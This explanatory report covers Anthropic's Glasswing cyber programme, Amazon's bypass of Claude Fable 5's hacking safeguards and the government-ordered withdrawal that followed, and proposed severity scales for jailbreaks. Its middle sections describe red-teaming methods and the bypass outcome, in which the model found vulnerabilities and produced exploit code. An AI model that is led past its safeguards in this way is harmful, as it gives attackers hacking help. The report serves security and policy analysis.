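Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, said he had received 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 published, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and still had nine to assess. VulnCheck links these reports to the OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October that leaves maintainers to check the findings themselves. The reports are therefore a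 poor test of findings that outside firms have reviewed, but they show how much work unchecked reports can create for maintainers.

Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each undisclosed finding to try to make it verifiable. Anyone who later receives the full description can calculate its hash and compare it with the published one. A match confirms that the text hasn't changed, but not that the finding is correct.

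### From one preview to three levels of access

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026: *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). The new members included energy, water, healthcare and communications organisations. Anthropic estimated that a successful attack on any of them could affect more than 100 million people. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was still negotiating its terms. Some partners helped Anthropic draft a scale for rating the severity of safeguard bypasses.

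Days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model with classifiers that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model. Anthropic reported in the system card that Mythos 5, Fable 5's less restricted counterpart, scored only modestly higher than Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single preview, which had limited one unreleased model to a list of organisations, with three levels of access for security professionals. The levels cover its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Classifiers block less for customers who qualify, depending on what they need and can show about themselves. Glasswing members moved to a level called Specialized Access.

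This is closer to OpenAI's approach with Daybreak, which it launched in May. OpenAI built Daybreak on GPT-5.5, a model it had already released, and on its Codex Security tool. The programme aims to help developers build protection into software, find flaws and check repairs. OpenAI combines greater capability with verification and "proportional safeguards".

OpenAI's approach lets more defenders start work sooner because many already have the underlying model. But attackers can use the public version too, so OpenAI relies on its safeguards to keep the most dangerous abilities from them. Glasswing initially relied much more on restricting access to the model itself. Neither programme's published results show which approach prevents more attacks.

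### Test, defence or commercial advantage?

The best argument for calling Glasswing a test is that members used the model on real software. Undiscovered flaws weren't listed anywhere, so the model couldn't have memorised them. A successful repair is also much better evidence than an engineer's first impression.

But members didn't use the same tasks, time limits or scoring. Measuring Mythos Preview's advantage properly would take a blind comparison with an older model on the same code. The members' results could help a company decide whether to use the model and what to fix, but they didn't determine whether the public would get it, because Anthropic had already decided against general release.

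The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he calls the claim "just not true" and the programme "a fantastic PR move". He objects most to the lack of detail, which forces outsiders to trust Anthropic. He is right about the partners' results, most of which outsiders can't check. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* independently found the model to be "a step up over previous frontier models". It covered hacking challenges and simulated attacks, so it doesn't settle whether Mythos Preview was also the best at searching large amounts of code for new flaws.

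Anthropic argues that Glasswing is a defensive measure because attackers will soon have similar models, whatever Anthropic does with its own. If so, every flaw that Microsoft or Mozilla repairs beforehand protects people outside the programme too. VulnCheck answers that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it attributes to Anthropic. That is weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated, because a defensive programme is supposed to get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them. The small number of known open-source patches is a stronger objection, because finding a flaw early gives defenders no head start if it is still unpatched when attackers get an equally good model.

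Companies that can repair their own code seem to have benefited most. This was also true of customers outside Glasswing, who used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says Mythos Preview is better than public models at finding the most sophisticated flaws, but many organisations could have fixed many flaws without it.

The commercial argument is that Anthropic warns of a danger and sells protection against it. The Decoder points to Claude Security, a paid product that searches code for flaws and suggests patches. Glasswing members also benefit. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could learn to use the model before competing security firms had it, with Anthropic paying for at least some of the usage. AWS's announcement of its Glasswing work also advertised a two-month free trial of its own security testing product.

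A company can profit from a real problem, so these commercial benefits don't show that the danger is invented. But they make it important how Anthropic chooses members and how soon it shares what they learn. A hospital that runs Windows benefits from Microsoft's patches without joining. A small software company that competes with a member gets no such help with its own code. In May, it could use only Anthropic's public models, though with fewer safeguards if it qualified.

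## How did Amazon's test of Claude Fable 5 lead to its withdrawal?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from the public two months earlier. Fable 5 had classifiers meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Amazon's researchers then found a way past some of these safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the US government. By the night of 12 June, Anthropic had shut the model down worldwide under a government order.

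Amazon declined to discuss its contacts with the government, so part of this account comes from unnamed sources in news reports. The table gives the basis for each step, with times in US Eastern Time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, and AWS starts selling it on Bedrock | Both companies' announcements |
| By 11 June | Amazon's researchers find a way past some safeguards | Anthropic confirms the finding, but the date comes from unnamed sources |
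| 11 June | Jassy warns senior officials | Unnamed sources in several news outlets |
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5 | An unnamed source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order | Anthropic's statement |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | News reports and Anthropic's statement |
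| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic and Lutnick |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Anthropic |

### What Anthropic tested before the launch

In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company's own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat these safeguards.

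Anthropic reported some test results in its launch announcement. A bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, produced no universal bypass in over 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and the model complied with none. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could spend 400 turns on a short hacking task and start again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Anthropic said only that Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than its earlier public models did.

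The most worrying result came from AISI, which made progress towards a universal bypass in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic disclosed this on launch day and said it was probably impossible to rule out such bypasses. It hoped to make them so slow and costly to develop that it could catch attackers first. A source close to Anthropic later said that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

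Anthropic set the classifiers to divert many probably harmless requests to the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a classifier that stops only clearly dangerous requests will miss some dangerous ones. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The main technical dispute later was whether Amazon's researchers had got beyond this margin.

### Whether Amazon tested before or after release

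Amazon appears to have tested Fable 5 after its release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers were stress-testing the "newly released" model that week and promptly told Anthropic what they found. Neither company has given a date for the test. Amazon would not confirm that it had tested the safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

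Some Amazon staff almost certainly had the model before launch day, since AWS had to have it running by then. The researchers may have started with an early copy too, because two days is a short time to test a model, write a report and get it to the chief executive. But nobody has reported that they did.

If the reported timing is right, Amazon tested Fable 5 after its launch, so this was not pre-deployment testing. Before the launch, Anthropic could have delayed the model to repair its safeguards without disrupting any customers. By 11 June people were already using it, so Anthropic had to either repair it while it was in use or withdraw it.

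### From Amazon's finding to the shutdown

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that made it identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic published this account after reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government.

Accounts of how the government heard about it differ. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call he had scheduled with White House officials on another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon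 called officials that night to share its report. The first account is more favorable to Amazon and comes from people close to the company.

The claim that Jassy raised the matter is fairly well supported, because several outlets reported it from their own sources. GeekWire credits The Information with the first report, which cited two people familiar with the conversations. Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown* relied on one source. David Sacks, a White House adviser, publicly confirmed part of the story, writing that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*.

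At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. Axios does not name them or report what they had found, so it is unclear whether they had their own evidence. According to Windows Report, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration asked security experts to validate Amazon's claims before acting.

On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The government then ordered that no foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without its approval. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, this was the first time the US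 government had ordered an AI company to restrict one of its models.

Amazon's report was probably the trigger for the order but not the whole cause. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the 111 they had approved to receive Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of having ties to China.

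The scope of the order also suggests a broader concern, since the government restricted Mythos 5 too. Anthropic had lifted that model's hacking safeguards for a small number of trusted security partners, so nobody needed Amazon's technique to get it to find flaws.

The more alarming claim that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass has much weaker support. Semafor cited unnamed sources who said the government suspected this, and the Executive Brief adds that it was unclear what evidence there was.

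### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

Sacks defended the government's decision publicly, writing that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "refused" to repair the bypass or withdraw the model, and that officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly". Senior officials told Politico that they used the controls as a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation, and Bessent told Amodei that he was making a bad decision, according to Fortune (2026). An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

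By contrast, a source at Anthropic told Axios that the 90-minute deadline came with no details of the supposed threat. In its statement that evening, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the order did not explain the national security concern. The company had read a report that it believed was behind the order, but it was evidently not certain.

These accounts are compatible. Anthropic could hardly have repaired the safeguards in 90 minutes, since the improved version was not in place until the end of the month. It could have suspended access voluntarily but seems to have declined. Whether that was reckless depends on how dangerous the bypass was and on what officials told Anthropic, and there is little public information about what they said.

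Anthropic also objected to how the government had acted. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It argued that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow bypass, developers would have to stop releasing new ones. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal policy organisation LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress did not write the powers behind it for publicly available AI services.

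### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists for the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. An attacker would therefore have gained little or nothing by using the bypass for these tasks instead of a different model.

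Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and reached a similar conclusion. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used only publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. She called the order an overreaction and said that defenders need this kind of help to keep up with attackers. Moussouris knows both security and export controls, on which she has advised the US government. But Anthropic gave her the report, and other experts can't easily check her reading because the report is not public.

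Known and planted flaws are a sensible choice for testing safeguards because testers can check the model's answers. But they show much less about how much of the model's ability a bypass can unlock. If a small model can find a flaw, getting Fable 5 to find it does not show whether the same technique would work on a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find.

Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models. Its evidence is strong for the flaws in Amazon's report but weaker for the technique in general. Anthropic could settle the question by trying the technique on much harder flaws and comparing the results with those of Mythos 5, but it doesn't describe such an experiment.

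This may be why the comparison with other models did not persuade officials. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a national security threat because they did not exceed Mythos's level. The official was arguing about what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards, whereas Anthropic was arguing about what the bypass had obtained.

Anthropic also played down the finding at first. Its statement of 12 June mentioned a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities but not the exploit code. Anthropic's later post about its safeguards lists exploit development among the activities it intends Fable 5 to block, yet the company had described everything Amazon's technique unlocked as routine defensive work. Defenders do write exploit code to check that a flaw is real or that a patch works, so the description may be fair for this example. But the demonstration was closer to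 what the safeguards are meant to stop than a reader of the first statement would have guessed.

### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

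If the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, though repeated attempts would also give Anthropic more chances to detect the attacker through its monitoring. The claim about the remaining cases is therefore as important as the 99%, but Anthropic gives no examples or data to support it. The 99% figure covers one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a new one.

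The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't said how large the increase is. At launch it reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, but it gave no equivalent figure when the model returned. Moussouris had warned of this tradeoff, saying that nobody could stop the behaviour without making the model worse at finding bugs.

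Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 blocked basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article whose publisher discloses a connection to Amazon's board. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding requests would go to Opus 4.8 and promised to improve the classifier. The biology complaints are harder to connect to Amazon's finding, because Anthropic was already sending most biology requests to Opus 4.8 at launch.

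Blocked requests can also cost developers money. AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* warns that the model refuses "materially" more often than earlier Claude models. AWS doesn't charge for a request that the safeguards block at the start, but if they stop an answer partway through, the customer pays for the part already generated.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" but gives no results from the test. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. If its researchers did think the original safeguards were that strong, the bypass alone looks like a poor reason for the shutdown.

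In July, Anthropic relaxed the rules for its next model, Claude Opus 5. It kept the same safeguards as Fable 5 but permitted some work on vulnerabilities in source code. Opus 5 is much weaker than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, so an attacker who got past its safeguards would gain less.

### What Anthropic promised the government

When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic announced four commitments. It described them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals.

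- **Testing before release:** Government evaluators will get expanded early access to models that "materially advance" abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
- **Sharing information:** Anthropic will notify the government of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse. It will also share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them.
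- **Joint research:** Anthropic will set up teams to work on shared priorities and provide computing for government tests.
- **A common standard:** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The first commitment could have the most practical effect, because government testers might find a bypass while Anthropic can still delay a launch. But the US government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, so early access doesn't guarantee that testers will find a bypass or that officials will agree on how serious it is. Anthropic also doesn't specify how long the evaluators will have, who decides whether a model qualifies, or whether it would delay a launch if the evaluators objected.

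Anthropic made other changes that don't depend on the government. Besides the severity scale it was drafting with Glasswing partners, it opened a programme for researchers to report bypasses and began setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

### Amazon's conflicting interests

Amazon's commercial interests were mixed. A shutdown could hurt its investment in Anthropic and its Bedrock sales. Amazon's own models compete with Claude, but Jassy reportedly raised concerns about every leading developer, and there is no good evidence that Amazon acted to harm a competitor. A simpler explanation is that it was worried about attacks on its own software.

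The motive also does not change the technical finding, since Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard. Amazon's position did change how the finding reached the government. A university researcher would normally report a bypass to the developer and wait for a fix, but Jassy could speak to the Treasury secretary the same day, before Anthropic and Amazon had agreed on what the result meant.

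On launch day, AWS advertised Fable 5 as having "strong safeguards" that made it suitable for broad use. Two days later, Jassy reportedly warned the government about those safeguards, but there is no sign that AWS warned customers or stopped selling the model before the order. Microsoft, by contrast, had published its doubts about Grok 4 alongside the model.

Amazon's fullest public comment was *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, published by AWS on 30 June. In it, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote that Amazon's AI Red Team had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable 5's protections. She said the result gave adversaries no "significant new security capabilities", but she did not mention Amazon's report or its contacts with the government. Amazon, which had found the fault, was about to start selling the model again.

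Amazon has the skill to judge the repair, and its researchers knew the original technique better than almost anyone. But its public assurance is not independent evidence that the model was safe to sell. Publishing the report without the prompts would have let outside experts judge how serious the finding was without relying on Amazon, Anthropic or a reader Anthropic had chosen.

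## How is the severity of a safeguard bypass judged?

When Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, there was no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. Developers had no common rule for which bypasses to fix first, and governments had none for when to step in. The problem will persist because new bypasses will keep turning up. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published also in June 2026 by a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt.

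In June, Anthropic and the White House were discussing how to score bypasses, according to a Politico report relayed in The Executive Brief's *White House and Anthropic pivot from export controls to AI security benchmarks*. In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only hacking, so it can't rate a bypass that gets a model to help with a biological weapon.

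### Five levels and four criteria

The levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. To choose a level, a rater scores the bypass on four criteria.

Capability gain measures how much more an attacker can do with the bypass than with existing tools, such as scanners, public attack programs and other AI models. The top score, 4, is for output that matches the work of human experts or greatly speeds it up, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the answers that work.

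Breadth measures how many different targets or kinds of attack a technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort an attacker who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. The score is high if one prompt usually works and low if the attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries. This is separate from capability gain, which concerns hacking skill, so a bypass that takes a lot of skill with language models to use can still be very useful to an expert hacker.

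Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the maximum score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

The rater adds the four scores, and the total determines the provisional level. Adding suits levels that are meant to grow exponentially if each point multiplies the risk. For example, if one more point always tripled the risk, two more would multiply it by nine. Zero points on such a scale doesn't mean zero risk, so a famous and effortless bypass that gave attackers nothing new could still get a fairly high total. Anthropic prevents this by stopping the scoring and rating the finding CJS-0 if capability gain is zero.

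In other cases, raters can raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic may raise it if, for example, a bypass will take a long time to fix, becomes worse in combination with other unfixed bypasses, or produces a single output dangerous enough to need a response by itself.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, cites two of the draft's examples, from opposite ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection (entering database commands into a website's input fields) is rated CJS-0 because common tutorials teach it.

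The rule about zero gain would probably decide the rating of Amazon's finding too. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the prompt was just "fix this code", which would make the technique very easy to use. But weaker models could do the same tasks, so the finding would be rated CJS-0 unless the technique also worked on flaws those models couldn't find.

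### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library. It became public in December 2021, and NIST gave it a severity score of 10 out of 10 (Beraud, 2024). IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered the flaw. Attackers could use it to steal data or install ransomware.

Anthropic describes two hypothetical cases in which somebody uses a bypass to make an AI model find the Log4Shell flaw. In the first, set in December 2021, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw, so the attacker gains a great deal of capability. The second uses a present-day model. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains no capability and the finding is rated CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

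The 2021 version also shows why Anthropic lets raters raise a severity level. A technique that could find Log4Shell and nothing else would score zero for breadth, which would lower its total score even with a tenth of the world's digital assets at risk. Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as grounds for a higher level.

### Why a rating goes out of date

A rating therefore depends on which other models exist when somebody makes it. Another developer can change the rating by releasing a new model, even if the model and the bypass being rated stay the same.

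A bypass can quickly become less severe when another model with the same skill becomes available. Anthropic tested how often models could develop a complete working attack on Google's Chrome browser. Mythos succeeded in 56 of 410 runs and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, in 50, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. In June, a bypass that unlocked this skill in Fable 5 would have given attackers a large gain. After GLM-5.3 appeared, the gain would have been much smaller, at least for attackers who could afford the enormous computing power needed to run GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed.

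The UK AI Security Institute found that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79*. If a bypass gets a high severity rating because it unlocks something only a closed model can do, that rating may be out of date in about half a year.

Ratings can also rise. If a confidential technique leaks, its discoverability score jumps from zero to the maximum. A rating is therefore hard to use without a date and a list of the tools the rater compared the model with.

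Anthropic makes the same comparison when it decides what Fable 5 should block. It tries to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. As those models improve, Anthropic has less reason to block such requests, and defenders should be able to use Fable 5 for more of their work.

### How the scale compares with software flaw scores

Anthropic borrowed the idea from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The main difference is that CVSS rates what an attacker can do to a machine with the flaw, while the CJS scale rates what a model adds to the attacker's existing tools. For example, Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10 because an unpatched server is as exposed now as it was in 2021, but a bypass that gets a model to find it today is CJS-0. CVSS has optional threat metrics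 that account for current attacks, but they don't change the base score.

The two systems also calculate their scores differently. According to CISO2CISO's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers of CVSS 4.0 sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups, had experts compare the groups, ranked them from least to most severe, and asked experts where the boundaries between severity levels should fall. Anthropic's sum is much easier to check by hand, but a point on one criterion counts the same as a point on any other. A bypass that provides a smaller capability gain can therefore score just as high if it is easier to discover. Anthropic gives no evidence that experts would weigh the criteria equally.

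An older scoring system for bypasses leaves out capability gain altogether. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score out of 10 depends on four fractions:

10 × (0.25 × vendors affected + 0.15 × models affected + 0.3 × subjects it can be adapted to + 0.3 × average quality of the output)

A trick that reliably gets every company's models to repeat a tutorial attack, but works for nothing else, would score 7 out of 10 on 0DIN's formula and CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. The 0DIN score is useful for studying how widely a weakness has spread, but the US government couldn't have used it to determine whether Fable 5 was dangerous. The security researcher Chema Alonso notes in El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) that many papers test a bypass only against lists of prompts that models should refuse, and he expects Anthropic's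 new scale to make the real impact clearer.

The history of CVSS also shows the risk of relying on a severity score alone. US federal agencies used its base scores for years to decide how quickly to repair flaws, but research found that using only the score to choose which flaws to fix first was no better than choosing at random, Resilient Cyber reports. The scores did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether attackers could reach it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those rules with a decision process based on more of the circumstances.

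Anthropic's scale has a similar gap, because none of its four criteria covers where a customer has installed the model. The same bypass is far more dangerous in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic can't know every customer's set-up, so customers would have to adjust the severity rating themselves, which most organisations never did with CVSS.

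### Who rates the model, and against what

A model's developer has an interest in a low rating. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors scoring their own flaws, and Techzine objects that Anthropic is trying to write the rules for the whole industry. Anthropic's ban on lowering a level only partly addresses the problem, because it applies only after somebody has chosen the four scores. A developer could still get a low rating by giving a bypass zero for capability gain.

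Capability gain is the score that outsiders can check most easily. If they have the tasks and the model's answers, they can give the same tasks to other public models and compare the results. But publishing the tasks may help attackers, so a developer would probably have to share them privately with someone it doesn't control.

Resilient Cyber would prefer an established security body such as OWASP to take over the work. OWASP is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and the article's author acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project. The founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, AWS, NIST and the National Security Agency, so the developers would have less control but still have a say.

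Even an independent rater would have to decide what counts as an existing tool. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, described the choice of baseline as an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Anthropic includes weaker AI models in its baseline but doesn't make clear whether a rater should compare against those models with their safeguards working or bypassed.

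Many severity ratings could depend on whether bypassed models count as existing tools. FAR.AI, which researches AI safety, ran the same attacks on four frontier models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It found hundreds of reliable bypasses in the two models with the weakest safeguards and none in the two with the strongest. If bypassed models count as existing tools, one company's poor safeguards lower the ratings of bypasses in everyone else's models. The lower ratings may accurately reflect an attacker's options, but a low rating would then be no evidence that a developer's safeguards are good.

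### Small gains that add up

Several minor bypasses might together help an attacker do something that none of them would allow alone. For example, one might help find a flaw and another might help write the code to exploit it. Anthropic lets raters raise the severity level when a bypass combines with other open findings. Raters can do this only if they know about the other findings, and it is unclear whether they can raise the level of a finding that has already scored zero for capability gain.

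Gains can also build up over time because the baseline rises as attackers' tools improve. Suppose bypasses in five successive models each make attackers 20% more capable than the tools available at the time allow. Each bypass might get a low rating, but after the fifth, attackers would be about two and a half times as capable as at the start (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5).

The best reply is that a rating is meant to help someone decide what to do about one bypass. Withdrawing the fifth model would remove only the last 20%, so a low rating is right for that decision. Governments that want to know how much more dangerous attackers have become need a different measure, such as a comparison with the tools available on a fixed date.

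### The industry's later version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. It too covers hacking. Raters score four criteria from zero to three, and the total gives a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware called the proposal "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it.

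| Criterion | Anthropic's draft, from lowest to highest | The Forum's version 1.0, from zero to three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools; expert-level help with severe consequences | Nothing beyond existing tools; about as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Breadth | One vulnerability; many targets or kinds of attack | One specific action or target; at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
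| Ease of use in an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries; works almost at once | An expert must steer the model; a novice can automate the attack |
| Ease of discovery | Months of specialist work, or kept secret; already public | Needs costly computing, special access or infrastructure; anyone can look it up |

The main change is at the top of the first row. Under the Forum's version, a rater can run the same tasks on a copy of the model without safeguards and compare the results to see how much of the model's ability the bypass releases. This is more precise than asking whether an answer is "expert-level", and it would help settle disputes like the one over Fable 5. But usually only the developer has such a copy, so outsiders would depend on the developer even more.

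The Forum also warns that a bypass with a score of zero may still be harmful. The score means that a company should handle the problem through its ordinary policies and security ratings. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum also plans to test the framework on different bypasses.

OpenAI's membership of the Forum makes wider adoption more likely, since it was not among the partners Anthropic named in July. It is harder to tell whether governments have adopted either scale. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that leading AI companies agreed in August to a voluntary system of US government reviews, but that the rulebook is private. Neither scale specifies a level at which a government should order a model's withdrawal.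 In June Anthropic promised to start deploying protections immediately for the most severe class of bypass, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, but it set no deadlines for less severe classes.

Apart from Anthropic's worked examples, no developer appears to have published a rating of a real bypass, though there have been plenty to rate. For example, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a universal bypass that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Having two teams rate that bypass separately and compare their scores would be a simple way to check whether the criteria are clear enough to use.

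## What do governments and outside evaluators test that companies do not?

Governments test AI models for most of the same dangers as developers do, such as help with hacking or biological weapons. But government testers can use classified information about real threats, run identical tests on rival companies' models, and have no product to sell when they judge the results. Some developers also give them access to a version of a model without its safeguards. What the testers learn depends on what each developer agrees to share, because no US federal law requires developers to submit a model for testing before releasing it.

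### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in August 2024, which CAISI later renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In September President Trump told federal bodies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Yes, we will make that change*, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

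The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other parts of the government can take part, and some testing can take place in classified environments. The classified testing is probably the hardest part for a company to reproduce, because people who know how a particular weapon works often can't discuss it with its staff.

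By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models and others on models already released. NIST doesn't say how many led a developer to change or delay a model.

Microsoft, Google and xAI signed about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which had alarmed governments, banks and utilities. Microsoft already tested its own models, but its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said CAISI offered additional "technical, scientific and national security expertise", according to Gold in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. NIST's announcement does not mention Amazon, which also builds its own models.

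The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) became Microsoft's second government tester on the same day, when it announced a partnership to evaluate high-risk capabilities, test safeguards and study how society can withstand harm from AI. AISI already worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

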